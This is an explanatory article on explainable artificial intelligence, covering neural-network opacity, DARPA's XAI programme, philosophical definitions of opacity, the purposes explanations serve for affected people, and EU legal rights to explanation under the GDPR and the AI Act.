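# Explainable artificial intelligence: opacity, explanation, and the gap between predicting and understanding

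## Deep learning's success in image recognition and the call for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems intelligible to people. Some of its methods mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced a program's answer. Others replace the program with a model simple enough for a person to follow line by line. The field grew quickly in the 2010s, after deep neural networks overtook other techniques at recognising images. Engineers could build these networks and measure how often they were right, but could not usefully explain how a network reached a particular answer. People who had to act on the answers wanted explanations so that they would know when to believe a network. Scientists wanted explanations because a network that predicts well may encode something about the world that nobody knew.

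### How a network comes to read digits

In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen builds a program that reads single handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the program receives 784 numbers and must return one of ten answers. Writing the rules by hand is harder than it looks. A 9 is roughly a loop with a stroke hanging from its right side, but some people leave the loop open and others curl the stroke, and each exception needs another rule.

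Nielsen's network contains no such rules. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. The 784 pixel values form the input layer. Thirty units form a middle layer, which researchers call "hidden" only because it is neither input nor output, and each of them receives all 784 values. Each of the ten output units, one for each digit, receives the thirty results. Each of these units multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and converts the total z to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The output unit with the highest value gives the answer. The whole network can be written as one formula with 23,860 adjustable numbers: 23,820 weights and 40 biases.

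Training sets those numbers, which start out random. The program runs images with known labels through the network and computes a cost,

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y − a‖²,

where n is the number of images, a is the list of ten output values for an image, and y is the list that the programmer wants, with a 1 for the correct digit and 0 everywhere else. Calculus gives the amount by which C would rise or fall if any one weight changed slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers C. In Nielsen's first run the program did this on 50,000 images, ten at a time, and went through the full set thirty times. Nothing in the procedure refers to loops or strokes. The programmer does choose the number of units and the size of the steps, and these choices matter a good deal (with a step size far too large, the same network did no better than guessing). But nobody chooses the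 weights, and the weights are what turn an image of a 9 into the answer "9".

Predictive success means accuracy on cases that played no part in training, since a network could score well on its training images by memorising them. Nielsen's 10,000 test images came from different writers than the training images did. In the best of three runs, the network classified 9,129 of them correctly after one pass through the training set and 9,542 at its peak. Guessing would get about 1,000 right.

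Nielsen offers a guess about how the network recognizes digits. A hidden unit might respond to one arc of a 0, and the output unit for 0 might add up the evidence from four such arcs. He then points out that the network need not work this way, and he calls its performance "somewhat mysterious", even though anyone can print all 23,860 of its parameters.

### The 2012 contest

The digit reader has a single hidden layer. A deep network has at least two and usually many more, so later layers can combine what earlier ones have detected. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that when a deep network is trained on images, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to particular arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects and then to whole objects. The main training algorithm, backpropagation, uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how the cost depends on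 each weight. Researchers already had it in the 1980s, but they didn't have enough labelled examples or computing power.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 categories, to train competing programs. Each program made five guesses per test image, and the organisers counted an error if none was correct. In 2012 a deep network called SuperVision, from the University of Toronto, won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, a team mostly from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, describes the winning design. The network had 650,000 units, 60 million weights and biases, and eight layers with weights, and it took five to six days to train on two graphics processors.

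The 15.3% figure is slightly flattering because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were trained on a larger portion of ImageNet. The results table in ImageNet (2012) lists another SuperVision entry that used only the supplied training images. Its error was 16.4%, still nearly ten points ahead of Tokyo. A single network reached 18.2%, so neither the averaging nor the extra data accounts for the gap.

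The other leading entries had also learned from data, but their makers had left less to learning. The Tokyo team first described each picture with measures that engineers had designed by hand, such as patterns of brightness change in small patches, local texture and overall layout, and then trained fairly simple classifiers on those descriptions, so a person could at least name what went into the decision. SuperVision learned the descriptions as well. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) note in the slides for their contest talk that every feature extractor began as random noise.

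The winners reported three findings about how their own network worked. They printed the 96 filters of its first layer, which responded to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. They compared activity in the last hidden layer and found that photographs of the same kind of animal in quite different poses produced similar patterns. They also removed individual layers from the middle of the network, and accuracy on the first guess fell by about two percentage points each time. These findings are real but limited. The last experiment, for example, showed that depth mattered but not what each removed layer had contributed.

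### Why accuracy did not settle the matter

In the prologue to the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer-vision conference once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered "no insight into how to design a vision system". They present the rejection as a failure of foresight, and neural networks did go on to outperform hand-designed systems by a wide margin. By 2015 deeper networks had cut the error rate by a further factor of three. But the reviewers had objected to a lack of insight, which a lower error rate does not provide. A hand-designed system embodies a hypothesis about which properties of an image reveal what is in it, and other researchers can test that hypothesis. SuperVision had an architecture, a training recipe and 60 million learned parameters, but it offered no comparable hypothesis to test.

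Users had a more practical worry, that they could not tell whether a particular output was wrong. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrated it with a system that outputs only the statement that a picture shows a cat, with probability 0.93. A mistake about a cat matters little, but the lack of explanation is more troubling for an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of video and often raises false alarms. A test-set error rate measures how often the software is wrong on cases like those in the test set, but it does not help the analyst decide whether the current alarm is false. A probability like 0.93 is not an independent check either, because the same network computes it.

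Expert systems, an older form of artificial intelligence used in the 1970s and 1980s, applied rules that programmers had written with the help of human specialists. Many could display the rules behind a conclusion. A medical program might, for instance, show that it had suggested meningitis because one of its rules linked that diagnosis to fever with a stiff neck. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha judge that these explanations fell short because a summary of a program's inner workings does not by itself give users something they can understand and work with. They also judge the systems too brittle for the complexity of real situations.

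This approach fails earlier with neural networks. People could read a display of rules because the rules had been written in concepts they already had. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton draw the same contrast in *Deep Learning for AI*, between a tradition that reasons with hand-designed rules and symbols and one that learns its representations from data. Learned representations don't come with names for what they represent. We can record every step Nielsen's network takes to classify a digit, including 23,820 multiplications and the sums and activation functions that follow them. The record would be complete and correct, but reading it would not explain to a person why the network answered 9.

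### How DARPA framed the problem

The best-known organised response came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015. David Gunning, who managed it, presented the plan to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, began with six questions a user might have for an AI system. Two are about a single output: "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Three are about the system's behavior over many cases: when it succeeds, when it fails, and "When can I trust you?" The last is how to correct an error. These questions need different kinds of answers, since a user may understand the reason for one decision and still not know when the system will fail. Gunning was less ambitious about correcting errors, writing that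 explanations would "perhaps" help with this and listing it as extra credit among the evaluation measures.

The stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because trust had to be appropriate, an explanation that made people trust a bad recommendation would count as a failure, even if it satisfied them.

Gunning divided the work into three parts:

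- **Explainable models.** Teams would develop learning techniques whose results people could follow more easily, with as little loss of accuracy as possible.
- **Explanation interfaces.** The same teams would design the displays, language and dialogues that put an explanation in front of a user.
- **Psychology of explanation.** A separate team would collect what psychologists know about explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict which explanations work.

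Eleven teams worked on the models and interfaces, and a group led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition worked on the psychology. DARPA foresaw several ways to make the models explainable. Teams could modify deep networks to learn features people can recognise, or train inherently interpretable models, which have a more readable structure from the start. They could also treat the original model as a black box and infer a simpler, approximate model from its inputs and outputs. This last approach gives a post hoc explanation, which is one produced by a separate method after training, but the simpler model may not work the way the original does.

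Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation can be assessed only by its effect on people, so DARPA planned to test explanations on users rather than judge them from the model alone. In the first evaluations, users were to perform a task using an explainable system with full explanations, with partial ones, and with none, and using a conventional system that offered no explanations. The evaluators were to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system's behaviour, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should.

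The briefing also contained a chart with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal one. Deep learning is at the top left, accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, are at the bottom right. The programme aimed to make models more explainable without making them less accurate. Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional", meaning that the positions reflect an expert's general impression rather than measurements on a particular task. Gunning and Aha later wrote that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, but other researchers have disputed this.

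### Understanding the model and understanding the phenomenon

The "you" in all of DARPA's questions is the machine, so a user who got good answers to them would understand the model. Scientists often want to understand the phenomenon the model is about, and for them the model is at most a means to that.

A person can understand a model completely and still learn little about what it models. Nielsen's chapter contains an example. As a baseline for his network, he tries a much simpler program, which computes the average darkness of each digit in the training data and assigns a new image to the digit with the closest average. It gets 22.25% of the test images right, more than twice the rate of guessing. Anyone can understand this program completely in a minute, but it teaches them little about written digits. They learn, for example, that a 2 tends to use more ink than a 1, but the amount of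 ink isn't what makes a digit a 2.

More accurate explanations would not by themselves close the gap between predicting and understanding. A correct explanation can show that a network relies on a certain feature of its input. To draw a conclusion about the world, and not just the network, a scientist needs further evidence that the feature has a stable connection with the phenomenon and doesn't just happen to accompany it in the training data.

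Nielsen describes a larger version of the problem. He recalls that early AI researchers hoped their machines would reveal the principles of intelligence, and perhaps of the brain, and considers the possibility that people will build working machines but understand neither the machines nor the brain. Philosophers have debated the more hopeful possibility that a network could help someone understand a phenomenon better even if they don't understand most of the network's own workings.

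## What it means for a model to be opaque

A model is opaque to a person who cannot know, or cannot grasp, the facts about it that matter for their purpose. The definition includes both conditions because a person can know every parameter of a network, such as Nielsen's digit reader, and still not grasp how it reaches an answer. Philosophers worried about such cases before deep learning became widespread, because scientists already relied on computer simulations too long for anyone to check by hand.

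### Humphreys's definition

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could not know them all, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys was answering the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that before the 1940s nobody had automated the steps from a theory to its results in a way that put some of those steps completely out of human reach.

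Opacity in this sense is relative to a person. A program may be opaque to the doctor who uses it but not to the engineer who wrote it. It may also stop being opaque to the doctor next year, which is why the definition mentions a time. Essential opacity is relative to a kind of being instead. No amount of study would let a human check every step of a large simulation, but a creature with a longer life and a better memory might be able to.

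Humphreys's definition depends more on the word "relevant", but he says only that what counts as relevant will depend on the kind of process. One reader of a mathematical proof may treat a step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. Philosophers have also long argued about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and display to know that the display shows something real. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, note that a narrow reading of "relevant" covers only the steps of the computation, while a broad one also includes modelling choices such as parameter values.

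Under this definition, a process is opaque to X if X doesn't know even one relevant element, so it matters which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication does, then every useful neural network is essentially opaque to everybody, and so is a good deal of ordinary software.

### Why speed is not the problem

In a 2004 book, Humphreys described opaque computations as too fast for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed can't be what matters. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone can follow, but anyone who doubts the result can work through the same multiplication afterwards. Length is a greater obstacle to checking. Creel's example is a computer-aided proof that solves thousands of separate cases. Someone could print them all and check the program line by line, but for a long enough program this would take more than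 a lifetime.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whose test Creel discusses, therefore includes a time limit. A model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Now consider a linear model with ten thousand terms,

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀.

At ten seconds per multiplication, one prediction from the linear model takes about 28 hours. The digit reader takes about 66 hours, and a single operation for each of SuperVision's 60 million parameters would take nineteen years without a break. The linear model does badly on this test, even though people usually think of linear models as transparent.

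A person can read each weight in the linear model on its own, because if x₃ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same, y changes by w₃, whatever the other inputs are. In the digit-reading network, however, the effect of darkening one pixel depends on the other 783, because the pixel acts through thirty hidden units whose outputs do not rise in proportion to their inputs.

Creel also objects to tests of this kind because stepping through a calculation connects only one input with one output. A program might have a few paths that are easy to follow and many that are too hard to follow. It would be odd to call the program transparent because someone could trace the path that leads straight to an error message.

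### Secrecy, training and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank people and their affairs, such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep the system secret. The people it affects may lack the technical training to read it. Or a learned model may be too large and complex for anyone to understand, including its makers. Burrell attributes the third form to a mismatch between optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason and attach meanings to things.

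These forms can occur separately. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the program secret, but the documentation indicates that it is not especially complex, so disclosing it might be enough for a trained reader to understand it.

A network can be opaque even when all its weights are public. An expert can read every line of the code and still be unable to say why the network gave a particular answer. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* criticises treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and govern it. Publishing the weights is still useful because it lets outsiders run experiments on the network, which is how they can start to understand it.

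### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that skilled people with full access to a program may still lack. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have the first without the second, or the first two without the third.

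Having one of these does not guarantee the others. Climate modellers join many smaller models, such as those of clouds, oceans and ice, and add patches that make the whole thing run but have no basis in theory. After enough patches, it can be hard to say what the program's algorithm is. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew what they wanted to compute, but when they compared results from two standard software packages, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, which corrupts the data even if the algorithm and the code are perfect.

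The division helps identify what is opaque about a deep network. With the weights and an input image, a patient person could trace the response of every unit, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense would know how the code works. Creel concludes that functional transparency is still missing, because the person would not know what rule the network uses to sort images or how much each unit contributed to the answer. Programmers do understand the *training* algorithm, since they wrote it and can state it in a few lines.

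### How a network learns and what it learns

The philosopher Florian Boge, as Doboszewski and Elder summarise his view, instead distinguishes opacity about how a deep network learns from opacity about what it has learned. Boge argues that these dimensions are independent because researchers can investigate either while ignoring the other. For example, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on artificial patterns of dots and measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output. They found that training went through two phases, and this finding did not depend on what the dots stood for.

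In particle physics, Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out collisions that had produced a hypothetical particle, then erased information about chosen physical quantities from the data. In one version of the task, the network still did better than chance after they erased the particle's mass, but not after they also erased a quantity related to the angles at which the collision products fly apart. The physicists had learned what information the network used without examining its weights.

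Humphreys later also called deep networks representationally opaque, according to Ratti (2026) in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, partly because they spread a representation over many units and people cannot directly tell what it refers to. Ratti contrasts this with psychiatry, where specialists may choose which features of a brain scan go into a model, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can defend their choice. Nobody makes such a choice when a network constructs its own features.

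Stein and Raidl focus on learning opacity, by which they mean that researchers do not understand how a network's weights change during training, or the effects that appear along the way. They attribute this to the dynamics of training, which they compare to those of complex natural systems. Lack of access can't explain it, since the people who train a network have its code, its data and every intermediate value of its weights.

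Training is sensitive to its starting point. In experiments by Kaiming He and colleagues, the same network learned a task when they drew its random initial weights from one distribution, and failed when they drew them from another that differed in a single parameter. Training also involves feedback. At each step, a weight wᵢ becomes

wᵢ − ε·gᵢ(w),

where ε is the step size and gᵢ(w) is the slope of the cost with respect to wᵢ. The slope depends on w, the whole list of current weights, so each weight's movement affects how the others move next. Finally, training is sensitive to the data. Koh and Liang altered one training image by an amount too small for the eye to notice, and the resulting network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

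Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because a procedure without these properties would be a very different way of learning. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that researchers are bad at predicting what a training run will do. Researchers may still be able to explain it afterwards, as Glorot and Bengio did in one of Stein and Raidl's own examples. They linked slow training to units stuck in a range where their output barely changes, so that the weights leading into them barely move. Stein and Raidl also think that coarser descriptions, like those scientists use for other complex systems, might help.

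### Hidden steps that do not matter

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses a calculation to argue that hidden steps are often harmless. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A recursive program treats it as 7 times the factorial of 6, which is 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on. It postpones every multiplication until it reaches 1, then multiplies back up to 7. An iterative program multiplies as it goes, keeping a running product and a counter. The two programs take different steps but give the same answer.

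A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can ignore which program computes them. A programmer who wants to track the state of the calculation as it runs can't, because in Sullivan's account only the iterative version allows that. The example helps clarify Humphreys's term "relevant" by showing that whether a step matters depends on the question someone is asking. It also depends on what they already know. Someone who had never heard of factorials would learn little from a program that computed them without showing its steps, but someone familiar with factorials would miss nothing important.

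Mathematicians can define the factorial without mentioning any program, and can check both programs against that definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of what makes an image a 9, which is why Nielsen trained a network. Many of the network's hidden steps may still be irrelevant to a given question, and Sullivan holds that scientific understanding suffers mainly from a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. But users need some reason to think that the hidden steps don't matter, and the factorial example doesn't provide one.

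### Whether people are any more transparent

Human experts are opaque too. A dermatologist cannot report what happened in her brain when she recognised a melanoma, and she may have reconstructed the reasons she gives afterwards. John Zerilli and colleagues have argued on such grounds that demanding more transparency from machines than people can offer is a double standard.

Some philosophers go further and hold that trust doesn't require looking inside. Doboszewski and Elder cite Durán and Jongsma's view that researchers may believe an AI system's results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that is right most of the time. On that view, we should judge the dermatologist and the network the same way, by their track records.

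A track record, however, is evidence of reliability only under conditions like those in which it was compiled, and networks can go wrong in ways that experience with people does not prepare us for. Ratti gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and no cancer by relying on non-medical information in the images. The network may perform excellently until it is given images from somewhere else. Doboszewski and Elder, who are optimistic about opaque methods, accept a version of this point. They think astronomers can use uninterpretable machine learning to reconstruct images of black holes, but only where other methods provide an independent check. For some proposed uses, they worry less about the network than about the simulations that would supply its training data, which are also opaque.

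An expert's reasons also give other people something to check. If the dermatologist says that the mole has an irregular border, a colleague can look at the border. Her stated reason may be an incomplete account of her thinking, but others can challenge it, which they cannot do with a bare probability of 0.93.

In science, the demand for transparency looks even less like a prejudice against machines. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register some 600 million collisions a second, and a sorting procedure keeps only about 100 of them. Creel reports that some physicists dislike the idea of using neural networks for this, since nobody could reconstruct why a network kept one collision and discarded another. They would surely complain just as much about a colleague who couldn't explain why they had discarded data.

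Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unreasonable to insist on knowing every internal step a machine takes before relying on it, since nobody asks that of a doctor. But people do ask doctors for reasons that someone else can check, so it is not a double standard to ask the same of a machine.

### What explanation methods could remove

Explanation methods can do little about secrecy. Outsiders can study how a secret model behaves if its owner lets them submit inputs, but they won't learn what data went into it. Lack of training is easier to deal with, through teaching and plain-language explanations. Faults in a particular run mostly need other remedies, such as logs and better hardware. An explanation might reveal that a risk score depends heavily on prior arrests, but Creel points out that identifying the racial bias in such a score requires knowing how the arrest data were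 collected. Learning opacity also remains, because most explanation methods take the finished weights as given.

Whether the opacity that comes from scale is permanent depends on which parts of the computation count as relevant. No method will enable a person to follow arithmetic with 60 million parameters, so if every step is relevant, the opacity is permanent. But a user may only need to know which features drive an output, or the general rule the network uses to sort its inputs, and a short description could in principle provide that. Any such description leaves out most of the computation. The omission may be harmless, as it is for the inner workings of a factorial program, or it may hide the cause of a future mistake. Researchers have to test which is true for each model and purpose.

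## What explanations are supposed to do for the people who use or are judged by a model

Suppose a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant has a 24% chance of failing to repay. The bank's limit is 20%, so it refuses her the loan. In a hospital, a neural network estimates an 80% chance that a chest scan shows a tumour, and a radiologist has to decide whether to send the patient for a biopsy. The applicant, the bank, the patient and the radiologist may all ask for an explanation, but they would use it for different things. Nobody can judge whether a model is explainable enough without knowing who needs the explanation and why.

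### Five uses for an explanation

One use of explanations is to find errors. The bank may have recorded a debt that the applicant repaid years ago. The network may have learned to respond to a label that technicians stuck on the scans of patients they already suspected of having cancer. Such a label is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it. People looking for such errors need a faithful explanation, one that is true of how the model computes its output, because an explanation that leaves out the label makes the network look sound. The explanation can be long and technical, as long as engineers can follow it. It succeeds if people who have it find more of the real faults than people who don't, without many false alarms.

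The radiologist needs to know when to follow the network. Suppose it is right on 90 of every 100 scans. If she always follows it, she will also be right on 90, and to do better she has to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. An explanation that leads her to follow the network on 95 scans instead of 80 may help or harm her, depending on how many of the 15 additional answers are correct. Her reliance, or how far she follows the network's advice, is appropriate when she follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

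If the applicant wants to contest the refusal, she needs an objection that somebody with the power to reverse it can assess. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a report by BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's observation that what a person needs to see depends on the right she wants to exercise. The applicant must see the errors in her data to have them corrected, and she must see which factors the bank used before she can complain of discrimination. An explanation can succeed even if it shows her that she has no case, because it saves her the trouble of complaining.

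She may also accept the refusal and ask how to get the loan next time. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with €3,000 less on your credit cards, we would have approved you". Programs find such changes by searching for similar inputs with a different result. The explanation succeeds if she gets the loan after paying off the €3,000, but she might not if the bank has retrained its model in the meantime. The patient has no comparable use for a counterfactual, because changing the scan until the network outputs "no tumour" would not change the lung. The loan has a milder version of this problem, because some changes would raise the applicant's score without making her more likely to repay.

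Finally, an explanation is useful for assigning responsibility only if it helps to connect a harm with the people whose choices caused it. If the radiologist orders a needless biopsy, somebody may have to answer for it, and an investigator will want to know which version of the network was running, who approved it for that scanner, what the radiologist saw on her screen and whether she had time to disagree. Most of this information comes from records, and an explanation of the network's calculation adds only a little. For instance, if the screen showed that the network had responded to a patch of empty background, the radiologist had a warning. The hospital might then blame her for a fault that its own purchasing department should have caught.

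### Lipton: one word for several properties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability varied and sometimes conflicted. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation.

Transparency covers several properties. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through a prediction by hand, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A scoring formula with ten inputs may be both, but one with 5,000 plainly named inputs is too long to work through by hand and is only decomposable. If engineers then replace "income" and "debt" with rescaled combinations of dozens of quantities, the formula is no longer decomposable either, although it is still linear. Linear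 models often need such heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. Lipton therefore questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

None of these properties guarantees that an explanation will serve a given use. The applicant could have the ten-input formula and still not know that the bank entered the wrong figure for her debt. Transparency is also not always necessary. Lipton suggests that people's trust may reasonably depend on *which* cases a model gets right as well as how many. If the network failed only on scans that experienced radiologists also get wrong, a hospital would have some reason to rely on it, however it worked internally.

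### Doshi-Velez and Kim: goals nobody can write down

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, meaning that the system's formal goal leaves out part of what people want from it. They distinguish this from uncertainty. A 24% risk of default is uncertain, but the bank can put a number on it and charge interest accordingly. It cannot do the same for every way in which a lending decision might be unfair, because nobody has a full list. Similarly, a hospital wants its network to be accurate on old scans, but also to work with next year's scanner and avoid the mistakes that hurt patients most. An explanation lets a person compare what the model does with aims that nobody managed to formalise.

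Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems need no explanation, such as those that sort mail by postcode or keep aircraft from colliding. In their view, an explanation is unnecessary when mistakes do little harm, or when engineers have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system even though it is imperfect.

This is a good account of why people look for errors, but a weaker one of why they contest decisions. Even if the bank wrote down everything that matters in lending and trained its model on that goal, the applicant could still reasonably ask why it had refused her, because she has an interest in checking that the bank followed its own rules in her case. Explanation is also only one remedy for an incomplete goal. Once somebody thinks of a missing aim, such as equal error rates for men and women, the bank can often measure it directly.

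### Miller: how people explain things to each other

Tim Miller focused on the people who receive explanations. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) recounts his objection that researchers mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had found out about this and draws four main conclusions.

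People ask contrastive questions. "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected, even if they don't mention it. The applicant may be asking why the bank refused her when it approved her last year, or when it approved her brother, who earns less. Both questions are about the same calculation, but to answer the first the bank has to say what has changed in her finances, and to answer the second it has to say how they differ from her brother's. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on Miller's survey, presents this as an advantage for engineers, because they need to explain only the difference between two cases, not the causes the cases share.

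Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes out of many, and their choice is biased. Explanations are social too, because the speaker fits them to what the listener already knows. A remark about the margin of a nodule can help the radiologist but would mean little to the patient. Lastly, people care more about causes than about probabilities. If the bank tells the applicant that repayments already take half her income, that sounds more like a reason than being told that a quarter of borrowers like her default.

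That last finding creates a difficulty for models that have learned only correlations. The sentence about repayments may correctly state what caused the *model* to give a high risk, but the applicant will probably hear it as a claim about what causes people to default, and the model's output is no evidence of that. Miller accepts that designers can't apply all his findings in every system. His findings also describe what people ask for and find natural, but an engineer searching for a fault may need the causes that a good conversationalist would leave out.

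### A short answer or a complete one

Suppose the bank's model uses 300 inputs. The bank could send the applicant a complete list of their contributions, which would be practically useless to her. Or it could send a letter saying that she has high card balances and a short credit history, which she can understand and act on. But the 298 inputs it omits may include her postcode. If the postcode raised her estimated risk, the letter would be true but would leave out the one fact that might have supported a discrimination complaint.

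Someone has to choose which reasons go into a short explanation, and the bank has an interest in the choice. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends that designers study impression management, the social-science term for influencing how others see you by controlling what they learn, and the ethical debates about it. The paper offers this as inspiration, but a bank could also use the research to influence how people see it. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones.

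An explanation that only persuades the radiologist defeats the purpose of having her review the scan. A coloured patch over something that looks like a nodule may convince her whether or not the network is right. If the display convinces her every time, the diagnoses will be only as accurate as the network's, even though the hospital is also paying for a radiologist.

Helping applicants can also conflict with the bank's aim of predicting risk accurately. The more exactly the bank tells people what would change their score, the more easily they can improve it without becoming safer borrowers. If borrowers learn that closing an unused account lowers their estimated risk, many will close one, and the model's predictions will get worse. The bank can reduce this problem by using inputs that borrowers can't easily change without becoming safer, but dropping the others may make the model less accurate.

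### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where Article 22 allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person may ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) leaves that dispute aside and reads the GDPR as mainly giving people information about automated decision-making, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

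The EU's highest court took a broader view on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least adequate reasons for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the EU court what the agency must tell her.

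According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for the data must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person being assessed can understand which of her data the system used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation, could be appropriate, but the judges did not require one in every case. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access where trade secrets are involved.

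The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible, mainly so that people can challenge decisions. A bank that uses a ten-input formula can comply fairly easily. If it uses a deep network, it can still say which data went in, but explaining how the network used them is harder. As Creel pointed out, a person can have every weight and still not know what rule a network applies. The bank would need a post hoc method to state the principles in plain terms, and would then have to show that the network really uses them.

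The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right. Under the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Several conditions apply:

- The organisation using the system took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, other than those listed for critical infrastructure.
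- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives her the same right.

Article 86 covers the loan applicant because Annex III includes credit scoring. If a machine alone refused her, she already has the GDPR right, and Article 86 adds nothing. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer makes the decision and uses the score as one consideration, although the GDPR may apply there too. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore describes Article 86 as lingering in the shadow of the GDPR.

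The patient is worse off. Software that reads scans normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and medical devices come under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably don't help either, since a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The patient has to rely on ordinary medical law and on the doctor's willingness to explain.

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed neither that date nor the article's wording. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date unchanged. But the amending law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The law firm Cobalt's guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the new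 date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027 and names creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. Until then, a bank can argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A model already in service on that date also stays outside the act until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most applicants will therefore probably be unable to use the right in Article 86 before December 2027, and some will have to wait longer.

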